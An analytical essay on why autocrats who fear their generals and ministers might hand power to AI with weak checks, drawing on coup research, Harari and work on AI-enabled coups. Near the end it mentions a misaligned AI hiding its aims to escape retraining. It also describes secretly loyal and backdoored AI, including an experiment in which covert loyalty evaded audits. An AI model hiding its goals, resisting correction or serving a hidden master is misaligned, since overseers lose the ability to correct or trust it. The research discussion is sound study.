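# Why Autocrats Who Distrust Their Subordinates May Hand Power to AI

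## Why autocrats fear the people who serve them

An autocrat is a ruler whom neither free elections nor independent courts can remove. Some autocrats head a ruling party, some lead a council of officers, and some have taken control of every important decision. In all three cases, their own generals, ministers and bodyguards can remove them, and quite often do.

The argument that autocrats may hand power to artificial intelligence (AI) starts from this weakness. A ruler who fears the people around him may come to prefer machines, and then give those machines more authority and check their work less than a ruler without that fear would. Several steps of the argument are open to dispute. The first step, that autocrats have good reason to fear their subordinates, has the strongest support, which comes from political scientists who were not writing about AI.

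### Why no ruler governs alone

A dictator needs other people to collect taxes, guard the palace, read intelligence reports and face down crowds. *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), by the political scientist Milan Svolik, starts from this fact. In its account, a dictator has one conflict with the population and another with the allies who help him rule it. In both, no outside authority can enforce agreements, and either side can resort to violence. If a dictator promises his ministers a share of power and then takes it back, they can only threaten to replace him, so that threat never quite goes away.

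Bashar al-Asad was training as an eye doctor in London when his elder brother, the intended heir to the Syrian presidency, died in a car accident in 1994. Bashar took office in 2000, backed by old comrades-in-arms, businessmen and ruling Baath Party officials whom his father had brought together to support the succession. His father had also spent his last years eliminating men who might have challenged it.

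Economists describe such relationships in terms of a principal, who assigns a task, and an agent, who carries it out and may have other aims. During the Great Leap Forward of 1958 to 1962, Mao Zedong (the principal) wanted grain, but China's provincial officials (his agents) wanted to keep their posts, and many reported harvests that did not exist. These false reports helped turn a bad policy into a mass famine.

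Those officials were lying to protect themselves, and few of them wanted Mao gone. Other agents do turn against the ruler, most directly through a coup. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other state insiders to unseat the sitting executive. Army officers overthrew Kwame Nkrumah, the president of Ghana, in 1966. Insiders can also leak the ruler's secrets. Colonel Ryszard Kukliński, a staff officer in communist Poland, copied Warsaw Pact documents for the CIA through most of the 1970s, and in 1981 he passed on his own government's plans for martial law. Finally, soldiers, officials or allies can defect, either by refusing to obey or by joining the ruler's opponents. In December 1989 the Romanian army stopped using force against protesters, and within three days the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu was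 under arrest.

### How autocrats lose power

Svolik's data show that dictators are removed by regime insiders far more often than by popular uprisings like Romania's. He identified all 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 by some route other than a natural death or a constitutional process such as an election, a vote of a ruling body or a hereditary succession. He could establish how 303 of them lost power. Regime insiders removed 205 of the 303, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings removed 32, another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed the other 16. Coups are still the most common cause if one excludes rulers who lasted less than a year and may simply have been inexperienced.

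The 68 percent is a share of irregular exits only. Roughly a third of the dictators in the data left office in a regular way or died in office, so insiders removed somewhat under half of all the dictators. Svolik also uses the word "coup" broadly, to mean any forced removal by insiders, with or without soldiers, including Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev as Soviet leader in 1964. The broad count is probably the right one for a ruler who wants to know whom to fear. If anything, it understates the danger from insiders, because Svolik treats Ceaușescu as defeated by the masses, who won only after the army had given up.

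However, not all autocrats face this danger equally. Svolik distinguishes rulers whose allies can still credibly threaten them from the few who have taken so much power that no ally can. Rulers of the second kind usually lose power in some other way. A foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein, an uprising overthrew Muammar Qaddafi, and Joseph Stalin died of a stroke.

Powell and Thyne's data on coups in the narrower sense include 457 attempts from 1950 to 2010, of which 227 succeeded. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a study of irregular transfers of power, uses a later version of the same data and reports 245 successes in 491 attempts from 1950 to 2024. In both versions, about half the attempts succeeded. Powell and Thyne count an attempt as successful if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days. They have also announced substantial revisions to the data, so the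 totals will change. The University of Illinois's Cline Center covers a wider range of events in its *Coup d'État Project*, which lists 472 realised coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026.

An even chance of success makes a coup tempting to an officer with a grievance, but attempts are rare. There were 491 in more than 12,000 country-years, or about 4 percent a year, averaged across democracies and autocracies. A ruler who faced that risk every year would have about a one-in-three chance of facing at least one attempt in a decade. The risk varies by country, however. Bolivia has had 23 attempts, while Venezuela has had 13, none of them successful. Successful coups have also become less frequent since the 1960s, so autocrats today have somewhat less to fear from them than their predecessors did.

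Coup plotters tend to be people the ruler or his government promoted. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2026) find in *Coup leaders* that soldiers lead most coups and that high-ranking officers are the largest group among the leaders.

### Guards who can shoot and advisers who will not speak

The core of the military problem is that a force strong enough to protect the ruler is also strong enough to remove him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma, and Svolik describes it as a moral hazard of repression. Soldiers can use whatever a regime gives them to put down its opponents against the regime itself, and once the ruler cannot do without them, they can demand what they want in return. The Honduran military seized power in 1956, made way for a civilian president, Ramón Villeda Morales, at the end of 1957, and gained complete control over its own budget and leadership.

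A recent example is Niger, where General Abdourahamane Tiani, the commander of the presidential guard, overthrew President Mohamed Bazoum in July 2023. Bazoum was elected and not an autocrat, but the dilemma does not depend on how a president came to office. Drawing on 15 interviews, Aksar, Lewis and Gauthier-Villars report for Reuters that Tiani feared he was next in line for dismissal and moved first. Two people told Reuters, in an account that VOA carried, that he sounded out a few select commanders beforehand and waited until large numbers of troops had left the capital for a town 20 hours' drive away. Other generals eventually backed him, according to International IDEA's *Coup d'etat removes President Mohammed Bazoum* (2023).

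On 29 August 2026, three years after Tiani took power, mutinous soldiers attacked the airport and the presidency (SABC News, *Rebel soldiers attack Niger presidency and capital*). Ehigiator (2026), in *Niger Junta Regains Control as Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport*, quotes a security source who said that the presidential guard had pushed the attackers back, and a diplomatic source who said that it had retaken the air base with Russian help. An African diplomat added that the guard was loyal to Tiani for now. The guard had saved the ruler it had put in power, but Tiani knew from his own rise that it could also overthrow one.

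A ruler can try to escape the dilemma by keeping his army weak. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali of Tunisia kept his small and short of equipment. A ruler who faces an armed rebellion or a hostile neighbour cannot do this, because he needs a capable army to fight them. McMahon and Slantchev, in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015), argue that the problem is smaller than it looks. A general who overthrows his ruler in the middle of a war has to fight the war himself afterwards, so a strong outside enemy can keep him loyal. On their account, the danger comes when the general and the ruler disagree about how serious the outside threat is.

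In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), the economist Ronald Wintrobe described another problem, which he called the dictator's dilemma. People who fear a ruler do not tell him what they think of him. The more power he has to punish them, the more warmly they praise him and the less he can learn from their praise, so he never knows how much support he has, either in the population or among the few people able to depose him. Wintrobe thought that rulers respond partly by overpaying the people whose support they most need. But a ruler still cannot tell whether those people are grateful, because the ones who are not will say they are.

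The guardianship dilemma is about weapons and Wintrobe's is about information, and a ruler can face either without the other. A statistical office can mislead him for years without being able to overthrow him, while a guard commander who gives his honest opinion could still use his troops to seize power. Trying to solve one problem can also worsen the other. Harsher punishment may deter officers from plotting, but it will make them more careful about what they report.

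### Coup-proofing and its price

Most autocrats arrange the state in advance so that plots against them are hard to carry out. James Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999), a study of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria, gives the standard description of how they do it.

The ruler first fills the posts that matter most in a coup, such as command of the armoured units near the capital, with relatives or members of his own tribe, sect or region. These ties help because people who share them would probably fall with him. Next he builds a second army with its own chain of command to the palace, like the Saudi National Guard or Saddam Hussein's Republican Guard. Quinlivan points out that this army only has to stop the units that could reach the capital before the ruler can react, not defeat the whole regular army. Finally, the ruler sets up several security services with overlapping duties, so that each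 watches both the army and the other services. An officer who tries to recruit a fellow plotter then risks approaching someone who reports to one of them.

Quinlivan adds that these rulers also paid their regular forces well and encouraged technical skill in them, so coup-proofing does not always mean keeping the army weak. These safeguards can also endanger the ruler. In 1984, while President Hafez al-Asad of Syria was recovering from a heart attack, his brother Rifaat sent the Defence Companies, which existed to protect the regime, into the streets of Damascus in a bid for power. An officer who expects to be purged also has a reason to act first, as Tiani did.

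Coup-proofing can lower the risk of a coup, but it makes the armed forces much less competent. When promotions depend on loyalty, a ruler's relative often advances ahead of a better officer. Rival armies do not train together, and they coordinate poorly in war. Coup-proofing also distorts and restricts information, an effect that receives less attention. Rival security services have strong incentives to exaggerate the plots they find and to hide what they know from one another, and a commander who needs the palace's permission to talk to the next division cannot pass on what he sees. Only the ruler receives all the reports, and each comes from somebody with an interest in alarming or soothing him.

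*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) explains why a ruler's preference for loyalty should grow once he has turned to repression. In the model, the ruler hires an adviser whose competence, θ, is the probability (between one half and one) that he reads the danger to the regime correctly. An adviser who sees danger can report it, and the ruler then takes a safe course that requires some sacrifice. Or he can lie and let the ruler walk into defeat. An honest adviser earns a wage, w. A liar receives a reward, R, from the new rulers if the old one falls, and a punishment, π, if the old one survives. If q is the prior probability that the regime is vulnerable, the adviser lies when R > w + (w + π) × (1 − q)(1 − θ) / (qθ). The fraction shrinks as θ rises, because a competent adviser who sees danger is nearly certain that the ruler will fall, and so has little fear of punishment.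 In a hypothetical regime that is vulnerable one time in four, with a punishment equal to three times the wage, an adviser who is right 60 percent of the time stays honest for any reward up to nine times his wage, whereas one who is right 90 percent of the time lies for anything above about two and a third times his wage. Repression makes a challenge less likely, but a ruler with a record of killing opponents is dangerous to leave alive, so whoever overthrows him will probably kill him. Because he has more to lose, he prefers a less competent adviser, and his decisions get worse as a result.

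This is a formal model, and it proves less than its title suggests. Egorov and Sonin call the evidence about the decision to invade Ukraine anecdotal, and they say their theory is about authoritarian regimes, not war. They have firmer support for the trade-off between loyalty and competence, citing empirical studies that find it in several settings. The trade-off arises because the skilled subordinates a ruler needs are also the ones he fears will be tempted to betray him. Egorov and Sonin also discuss an awkward case, Francisco Franco, who brought competent technocrats into the Spanish government late in his rule, between 1957 and 1959. Repression in Spain had fallen steeply by then, which fits the model.

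### Justified fear and paranoia

The ruler in this model calculates correctly at every step, yet he still passes over able advisers who would never have betrayed him. He cannot see R, the reward that would tempt a particular adviser to betray him, so he has to choose based on how R is distributed across advisers in general.

A rough calculation shows why a ruler might dismiss a group of officers even if he knows that most of them are innocent. Suppose that one senior officer in twenty would join a plot, and that the security service has a fairly good test, which flags 90 percent of plotters and 10 percent of loyal officers. Out of 1,000 officers, it will flag 45 plotters and 95 loyal officers, so about two thirds of the suspects are innocent. Dismissing them all still makes sense for the ruler if overlooking a plotter would harm him more than about twice as much as losing a loyal officer.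 For a ruler who expects that a coup would kill him, the harm is far greater than that.

Paranoia is fear that no longer depends on the evidence or on what is at stake. A rational ruler worries less about an officer who has lost the means to hurt him, and he considers that dismissing one officer may lead others to start plotting. A paranoid ruler does neither. This distinction is hard to apply to a living ruler because, from outside, a purge can look the same whether it comes from sensible precaution or delusion. Svolik's distinction between kinds of autocrat offers some help. If a ruler has already stripped his allies of any power to threaten him and goes on purging them, his fear is probably greater than the danger.

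On 11 September 2026, two weeks after a thwarted mutiny, Niger's ruler, Tiani, replaced the chief of staff of the armed forces, General Moussa Salaou Barmou. Barmou was one of the key men Tiani had appointed after his own coup. The official statement gave no reason for the change, according to Vanguard's *Niger appoints new chief of staff after thwarted mutiny* (2026). Deutsche Welle's *Niger* (2026) mentions an unconfirmed report that Barmou was under house arrest within days. He may have known about the plot, failed to notice it, or done nothing wrong. A ruler in Tiani's place, unable to tell which, could rationally have dismissed him in all three cases.

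## The argument from distrust to delegation, step by step

A ruler who dismisses a suspect general has to appoint another, and he has the same reasons to fear the new man. Purges, rival armies and generous pay all run into this problem, because at the end of each there is still a person with the means to hurt the ruler. A machine in the same post might look safer. The argument that fear of subordinates leads autocrats to hand power to AI builds on that hope, and it has five premises:

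1. Rulers expect some of the people who serve them to betray them.
2. They believe that a machine in the same job is less likely to betray them.
3. Machines can do enough of the work to be useful, and rulers are able to install them.
4. The fear that makes rulers prefer machines also makes them let fewer people check the machines.
5. Rulers distrust AI as well, but not enough to cancel the effect.

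If all five hold, distrustful rulers will delegate more to AI, and with weaker checks, than a cautious principal would. To delegate is to give an agent authority to advise, decide or act on one's behalf. The cautious principal, used here for comparison, has the same tasks and tools as the ruler but no special fear of his own staff, and he judges the likelihood of AI failure accurately.

The first three premises show only that a ruler will delegate more. The argument needs the fourth because a ruler could install many machines and still pay independent engineers to test every one. It needs the fifth because a ruler who suspects everybody may well suspect a computer too. The second and fifth premises concern what rulers believe, so a ruler who is wrong about machines will delegate just as much as one who is right.

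### Harari's choice between subordinates and machines

The historian Yuval Noah Harari makes a version of this argument in his book *Nexus* (2024). According to a reader's summary, *Nexus, by Yuval Noah Harari*, he imagines a dictator whose security algorithm wakes him to warn that the defence minister is about to stage a coup. If the dictator ignores the warning, he may be killed, but if he acts on it, he has let the algorithm decide who in his government lives and dies.

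Harari argues that dictators must choose between the danger of depending on subordinates they cannot trust and the danger of relying on AI instead. A dictator who relies on AI needs someone to supervise it, but anyone with the expertise and authority to do that could also restrain the dictator. Harari calls this the dictator's dilemma, but Wintrobe used that name for a different problem. Harari's problem is closer to the guardianship dilemma, with the AI's supervisors in place of soldiers.

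Harari defends the first premise with Roman history. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he told Gardels that generals, governors and relatives had killed, overthrown or manipulated dozens of emperors, while no democratic revolution ever toppled one. The comparison is a little unfair because hardly anyone in imperial Rome attempted a democratic revolution, but Svolik's figures for modern dictators support the same conclusion. Harari also has a real argument for the fourth premise, namely that competent supervisors of the machine threaten the ruler.

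Harari's case for the second premise is weaker. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *Nexus*, he thinks that regimes used to treating their leader as infallible are prone to treat AI the same way. But the argument works only if the ruler himself trusts AI, and it is his subjects who are supposed to believe in his infallibility. A ruler who has heard frightened officials praise his judgement for years may have learned to discount claims that anyone or anything is infallible. Harari also gives rulers reasons to doubt AI. A regime can jail or frighten a journalist but not a chatbot, and a chatbot trained on official Russian texts might take the constitution's promise of free speech literally.

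The fifth premise is false if autocrats follow Harari's own advice. He told Gardels that a dictator "should be terrified by AI", because the dictator would be bringing into the palace a subordinate more powerful than himself that he could not control. In another interview, Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari warned that an autocrat who gives AI too much power might become its puppet. He can accept that autocrats might follow his advice, because he is warning rather than predicting, and because he thinks a handful of reckless rulers could endanger everyone else. He does not establish the stronger claim that distrustful rulers in general delegate more.

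Harari has since applied the same reasoning to people who are not dictators. In an afterword to *Nexus* written in March 2025, he says AI industry leaders are racing because they do not trust other humans, yet they assume they will be able to trust the superintelligent systems they are building. In a later interview with *The Economist*, carried by Hindustan Times as *Yuval Noah Harari on the economic and political perils of AI*, he said that many people trust the bitcoin algorithm more than they trust good bankers. Both examples fit the second premise, that distrust of humans goes together with trust in machines. Neither is strong evidence of how a ruler would choose a bodyguard, because a saver who is wrong about bitcoin loses only money and can usually withdraw some of it first.

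### Rulers who no longer need people to cooperate

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar focus on a ruler's dependence on other people rather than his fear of them. They argue that this dependence spreads power across society, even against his wishes, because soldiers, civil servants and workers can each withhold their help. Sufficiently advanced AI would end this dependence. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with systems loyal only to him, and strikes or civil disobedience might then achieve little. He could eventually also replace the allies who had helped him to power.

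In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson told Filan that someone who wants to concentrate power today needs an ideology or a justification that his supporters can rally behind, and some officials will still balk at measures such as extreme surveillance. AI systems could carry out the same instructions "with far fewer qualms". Davidson also mentioned a military government in Ghana that eventually handed power back because so much of society was dissatisfied with how it governed. He thinks that with powerful enough AI, such a government might be able to replace the people who would not cooperate.

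This argument mostly supports the third premise, and it depends on future technology. Forethought considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning, and can control robots that could replace soldiers. In April 2025, its researchers said these abilities were far beyond those of AI systems at the time.

A ruler might need much less than full replacement, however. Davidson told Filan that a coup could succeed if 10 percent of a military's machines were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90 percent did nothing. He relies on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers want to join the side they expect to win, so plotters seize the radio station and announce that they have already won. The same logic should help a ruler defend himself. If every officer knows that a modest force of machines around the palace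 will fight, the plotters' declaration of victory becomes harder to believe. Davidson does not make this defensive argument, but it follows from his account.

On the second premise, Forethought argues that developers could make an AI workforce unwaveringly loyal to one person, whereas human personnel have to be won over and kept loyal. This is a claim about what is possible, not about what rulers believe. Forethought adds that AI systems will not be slavishly loyal by default, and it expects pressure in government and the military to make them follow the law as well as the leader. That pressure would presumably be weaker where no independent court can enforce the law against the ruler.

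They do expect scrutiny to fall, but mainly because wars, pandemics and political instability could lead governments to deploy AI in a hurry or under emergency powers, rather than for the reason given in the fourth premise. Those pressures could lead even a ruler with perfectly loyal staff to deploy AI hastily. As for the fifth premise, they think people are less likely to use AI for a coup if it is obviously misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its principal did not intend. They worry about AI that hides its aims, because a plotter might use it to take power and then lose that power to the AI.

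The two accounts therefore support different parts of the argument. Harari explains why a ruler would want machines and would resist supervision of them, but says less about whether the machines could do the work. Davidson and his colleagues explain what machines would let almost any ambitious leader do, in a democracy or an autocracy, but fear of subordinates plays little part in their account.

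A more recent essay, *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, comes closest to joining them. It summarises a *Foreign Affairs* article that its author wrote with the security expert Bruce Schneier. The essay starts from the trade-off between loyalty and competence, which a dictator could escape by using AI to monitor his subordinates or to replace them. The author is doubtful because AI systems still require engineers and data scientists.

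If AI surveillance makes officials less likely to plot, the ruler has less reason to replace them. But he has still delegated something important, because he now relies on AI to identify which officials to fear.

### A simple model of the ruler's choice

Suppose a ruler can give a post to a person or to a machine. Let p_h be the chance, as he sees it, that the person will betray him, p_m the chance that the machine will, and L the loss he would suffer from a betrayal. For a machine, "betrayal" includes failures that occur because it is misaligned, because its makers gave it a secret loyalty (a hidden disposition to serve someone else), or because a rival hacked it. Both the person and the machine also make ordinary mistakes, with expected losses e_h and e_m.

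The ruler expects to lose p_h × L + e_h if he appoints the person, and p_m × L + e_m if he installs the machine. He therefore picks the machine when

(p_h − p_m) × L > e_m − e_h.

The left side is the protection from betrayal that he thinks he gains, and the right side is the extra losses from the machine's errors.

These numbers are illustrative. Let L be 100 units, p_h 5 percent and p_m 1 percent. The ruler will accept a machine whose errors do up to 4 units more damage than the person's. A cautious principal with the same L and p_m, who puts p_h at only 0.5 percent, gets a left side of −0.5, so he requires a machine whose errors do at least half a unit less damage than the person's. The ruler, but not the cautious principal, will delegate to any machine that falls between these two thresholds.

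Higher stakes make a ruler prefer machines only if he already believes that they are safer than people. If L doubles, perhaps because he now expects his successors to kill him, he will put up with 8 extra units of error, but the cautious principal will demand a machine that is a full unit better. If a ruler thinks that people and machines are equally treacherous, L does not affect his choice.

The model also shows how strong the fifth premise must be. Suppose the ruler is suspicious of AI too, and puts p_m at 3 percent instead of 1. He now tolerates 2 extra units of error. At 5 percent he tolerates no extra error, which is still laxer than the cautious principal. The two agree only when the ruler's p_m reaches 5.5 percent. The effect survives as long as a ruler's fears add less to his estimate for machines than to his estimate for people. This is a weaker condition than the second premise,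 and a ruler could meet it while thinking AI quite dangerous.

Similar arithmetic applies to the fourth premise. An inspector finds errors in the machine, but he could also sabotage it or sell its secrets. If he could do 20 units of damage that way, a fearful ruler who thinks there is a 5 percent chance of it will hire him only if he prevents more than 1 unit of damage from errors. A cautious principal who puts the chance at 0.5 percent will hire him if he prevents more than 0.1 units. So the fearful ruler does without some inspectors whom the cautious principal would hire.

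A serious objection to this is that a ruler could respond to distrust of AI as the rulers Quinlivan studied responded to distrust, by adding watchers, and set rival teams to inspect it. Whether he does probably depends on what an inspector has to know. An informer in a barracks can report on his colonel without learning how to command the division, but someone who understands a military AI system well enough to find its faults may also understand it well enough to misuse it.

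A ruler's existing precautions affect the comparison too. Suppose that instead of the able officer, who has a 5 percent chance of betraying him, he can appoint a cousin whose chance is 1 percent but whose mistakes do 4 more units of damage. The machine then only has to make fewer mistakes than the cousin. A machine can more easily outperform the people in charge in a state that has promoted loyal but mediocre people for years, so the third premise may come true earlier there than in a well-run army.

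The model treats each post separately, but many machines may share one underlying system. Forethought warns that a whole AI workforce could derive from a few compromised systems, in which case the machines might all fail at once. If a fault in the shared system would do the ruler 500 units of harm instead of 100, a 1 percent chance of it is as bad for him as a 5 percent chance of betrayal by one officer, and the machine's advantage disappears. The model also leaves out the time it takes to install machines. Officers who learn that the ruler plans to replace them have a new reason to move first, as Tiani did in Niger, so p_h may rise before the machines are ready. They can also just obstruct the installation. According to *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Chinese local governments began to roll back an AI anti-corruption system in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats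 it monitored.

The conclusion holds even if the ruler makes no mistake. If his general really has a 5 percent chance of betraying him and the machine has a 1 percent chance, he is right to accept the worse machine, at least for his own purposes. He is weighing his own losses, and much of the harm from its errors may fall on other people. If he has misjudged the machine, he also harms himself. If p_m is actually 6 percent, the ruler who accepted 4 extra units of error is 5 units worse off than if he had kept the general.

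### Telling distrust from other motives

Governments that trust their staff also buy AI, so an autocrat who automates his army or ministries does not necessarily distrust them. Forethought expects competition to drive military automation, and lists better services, greater efficiency and more loyal workers among the reasons for governments to automate. Harari told Spotmedia that Soviet officials could not analyse all the information that reached Moscow, but that AI might do it for a modern dictatorship. A ruler may also automate because he lacks skilled people.

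These motives predict different things about where machines appear and when a ruler would lose interest in them.

| Motive | Where machines should appear first | What should weaken the demand |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of betrayal | Posts from which insiders could hurt the ruler, even if people do the work well and cheaply | Good evidence that the staff are loyal |
| Cost or efficiency | Large, expensive workforces with routine tasks | Cheaper labour or dearer machines |
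| Speed | Tasks that people are too slow for, such as stopping incoming missiles | More time to respond |
| Foreign competition | Units that face a foreign enemy | An easing of the rivalry |
| Too much information at the centre | Planning, statistics and intelligence offices | Decisions moved to lower levels |
| Lack of skilled staff | Vacant or badly filled posts | A supply of trained recruits |

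The strongest evidence that distrust is the motive would be a ruler who replaces capable people with an AI system that does the job worse, in a post where a traitor could do great damage, while his budget and foreign enemies stay the same. None of the other motives explains that choice well. The evidence would be even stronger if he did this soon after a failed coup or a defection, and if comparable governments that had no such scare kept people in similar posts.

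Weak checks are harder to interpret, because a government in a hurry also skips tests. To tell haste from fear, one would have to look at who does the checking and whether the checks stay weak after the emergency ends. A government in a hurry shortens tests no matter who runs them, and only while the emergency lasts. A ruler who fears his subordinates would be more likely to choose inspectors for their loyalty, or to stop any of them from seeing the whole system, and to keep doing so in quiet times.

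Officials' statements about their motives are of limited use, since a ruler has little to gain by announcing that he fears his generals. Officials sometimes give other reasons. Margarita Simonyan, the head of the Russian broadcaster RT, has said that some of its news anchors do not exist. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* offers this as an example of replacing subordinates who might turn on the regime, and cites Marina Ovsyannikova, who walked onto a live Russian news broadcast with an anti-war sign. But the advantages Simonyan listed were that such anchors need no salary or insurance and that the police will not arrest them or search their homes. She did not mention Ovsyannikova, though she may also have had her in mind.

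One motive can also cause another. A ruler who purges his officers out of fear soon runs short of skilled ones, and he may then buy machines to fill the gaps. An observer would see a staff shortage, and the ruler could truthfully give it as his reason. To find out whether distrust is also a reason, the observer could wait until the ruler has trained replacements and see whether he gives them their predecessors' jobs.

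## Whether a machine can be loyal to a ruler

A ruler who replaces a general with a machine is betting that the machine is less likely to betray him. If he is wrong, he has replaced a man he could at least watch and threaten with something worse. Whether the bet is a good one depends partly on what he means by loyalty, since people use the word for at least three things.

### Three meanings of loyalty

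The simplest kind of loyalty is obedience. An obedient officer does what the ruler tells him and stays within the limits the ruler sets, but he need not care about the ruler. A clerk who stamps whatever the palace sends him will do the same for the next ruler.

Loyalty can also mean sharing the ruler's aims. An old comrade who wants the regime to survive will report a plot nobody asked him to look for, and may question an order he thinks will ruin the ruler. No set of orders covers everything, so a ruler needs some of this loyalty from anyone who has to use his own judgement.

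Finally, people may call a servant loyal because he has no interests or allies of his own, and so no reason to turn against his ruler. Most of al-Salih Ayyub's troops deserted him before he became sultan of Egypt in 1240. He bought large numbers of enslaved boys, many of them from the steppes north of the Black Sea, and raised them as soldiers known as Mamluks. They had no families in Egypt to favour, but they became allies of one another. In 1250, a few months after his death, they killed his son and heir, and Mamluks then ruled Egypt for more than two and a half centuries.

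An AI system could be loyal in some of these ways and not in others. Obedience is the easiest to train and to measure. Shared aims are much harder to establish, because a system whose goal is the ruler's survival may behave in tests exactly like one that has only learned what its testers reward. It is also unclear whether the ruler should ask for loyalty to the regime or to himself. A system trained to protect the regime may one day treat him as a threat to it. If engineers train it to protect him personally, they have to decide what it should do when he is senile or being forced to give orders at gunpoint. The case for trusting a newly installed system starts with its lack of outside interests and allies, such as relatives in the officer corps.

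### Why a machine might be the safer servant

Most of the reasons officers turn on a ruler do not apply to a machine. A rival cannot offer it a ministry or threaten its children. It has no career to lose in a purge, so it has no reason to turn on a ruler to avoid dismissal, as Tiani reportedly did in Niger, unless its training has given it a goal that dismissal would block.

Engineers can also test a machine's loyalty in ways that a ruler cannot test a general's. They can stage the same conspiracy as often as they like to see whether an AI system joins it, returning the system to its original state each time. A general tested repeatedly in this way would soon notice, and might respond by conspiring against the ruler.

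Some evidence suggests that such tests work. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the AI company Anthropic's usual tests would expose a model that was trying to sabotage the company. A human auditor, working with an automated one, identified all three saboteurs and did not accuse either of the two harmless models. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, whereas a general plotting a coup would hide it.

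A ruler can also copy an AI system that has served well in one post into a hundred others, whereas one general's good record is little evidence about the next general. If engineers find a fault in the system, they can correct it in every copy.

### What a ruler cannot do to a machine

Rulers keep doubtful officers in line with pay and fear, neither of which works on a machine in the ordinary way. In Egorov and Sonin's model, an adviser who cares about neither wages nor punishment lies for any reward, however small. A machine will therefore never lie for gain if a plot could not advance any of its aims, but nothing will deter it if the ruler's fall would serve even one of them. Many officers are in between. They would betray the ruler if it were safe, and they stay loyal because it is not. With machines, the ruler loses the means of keeping such servants loyal.

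The legal scholar Veitch (2025) makes a broader version of this point in *Algorithmic A-Legality*. Law works largely through sanctions, which neither motivate nor deter autonomous AI, and he thinks the strictest authoritarian states are as exposed as democracies. He goes too far if he means that nothing can restrain such a system, since its operators may still be able to switch it off or retrain it. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists who might tamper with an AI system and what each of them faces if caught. A human insider faces criminal prosecution, while a misaligned AI faces retraining, modification or decommissioning.

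The threat of retraining could deter a system that has its own aims and can foresee losing them. But such a system would also have a reason to hide those aims until nobody could retrain it, just as the subjects of Wintrobe's dictator hide their disloyalty because they fear punishment.

A ruler who cannot deter a machine depends on its having the right aims to begin with. Developers shape those aims indirectly, by choosing examples and rewarding some kinds of behaviour, and the system can learn something other than what they intended. Nobody can check the result against a complete list of what the ruler wants, because no such list exists.

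The ruler also has to ask who can give the machine orders. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a document called the Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave and which instructions take priority. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the highest-level instructions come only from the document itself, and users can override only the rules that the company has placed at their level. A government that rented such a model would therefore rank below the company. Whoever updates the model can change its behaviour overnight, and whoever hosts it can turn it off. A ruler who runs his own copy on his own computers avoids some of these problems, but the copy's earlier training will still affect how it behaves, and the engineers who maintain it will still have leverage over him.

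Even a perfectly obedient machine obeys only the person it takes to be the ruler. Forethought points out that AI systems will by default have less information about their situation than people do, which makes them easier to fool. A plotter might not have to win over an AI palace guard if he could convince it that the ruler was dead, or that his own orders came from the ruler.

### Secret loyalties

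Forethought distinguishes AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader from systems that appear to serve an institution while secretly working for someone else. An autocrat would welcome a system that was openly loyal to him, but one with a secret loyalty to someone else would be like a spy on his staff. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think an executive at a leading AI developer is the most likely person to plant a secret loyalty, but they also mention government officials, senior employees and foreign adversaries.

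They worry most about what happens once AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. An executive could tell one generation to make the next secretly loyal to him, and each generation could pass that loyalty on until a system that had it ended up in an army. In April 2025 they thought it would still be very difficult to plant such a loyalty in a prominent system without anyone noticing. The deception researchers had managed to train into models was basic and easy to discover.

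Computer scientists had already studied backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that the attacker behind an ordinary backdoor chooses the trigger and the system's response during training. A secretly loyal system might decide for itself when and how to help its master. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026) therefore describes such systems by how wide a range of situations activates them and how freely they choose what to do. The extremes are a drone that refuses to fire when it receives a certain code and something like a courtier who spends every day looking for ways to help the ruler's rival.

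Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built a limited form of secret loyalty into small, freely available language models of three sizes to see whether auditors could find it. They trained the models to favour one politician by encouraging users with extreme views to act on those views, and to behave normally otherwise. The models gave this encouragement in about 70 percent of the conversations meant to trigger it, and in at most about one in 40 similar conversations that were not.

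Auditors who could only question the models did badly. Five techniques found nothing, even when the auditor knew which circumstances activated the loyalty. When the auditor knew which politician the models favoured, the most successful technique exposed the loyalty 17 percent of the time in one model. This was partly because the loyalty was so narrow that it often stayed inactive during an audit, so these results are weaker evidence about a system that works for a rival all day.

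Inspecting the training data worked better. When one in eight training examples taught the loyalty, so did five of the seven examples that an automated monitor rated most worrying. When the share fell to about one in 32, one of the three examples rated most worrying taught it. These numbers are tiny, but a single suspicious example can be enough to start an investigation. Lamerton and Roger warn that an attacker might craft data that such a monitor would miss. They did not test methods that examine a model's internal workings, which may work better.

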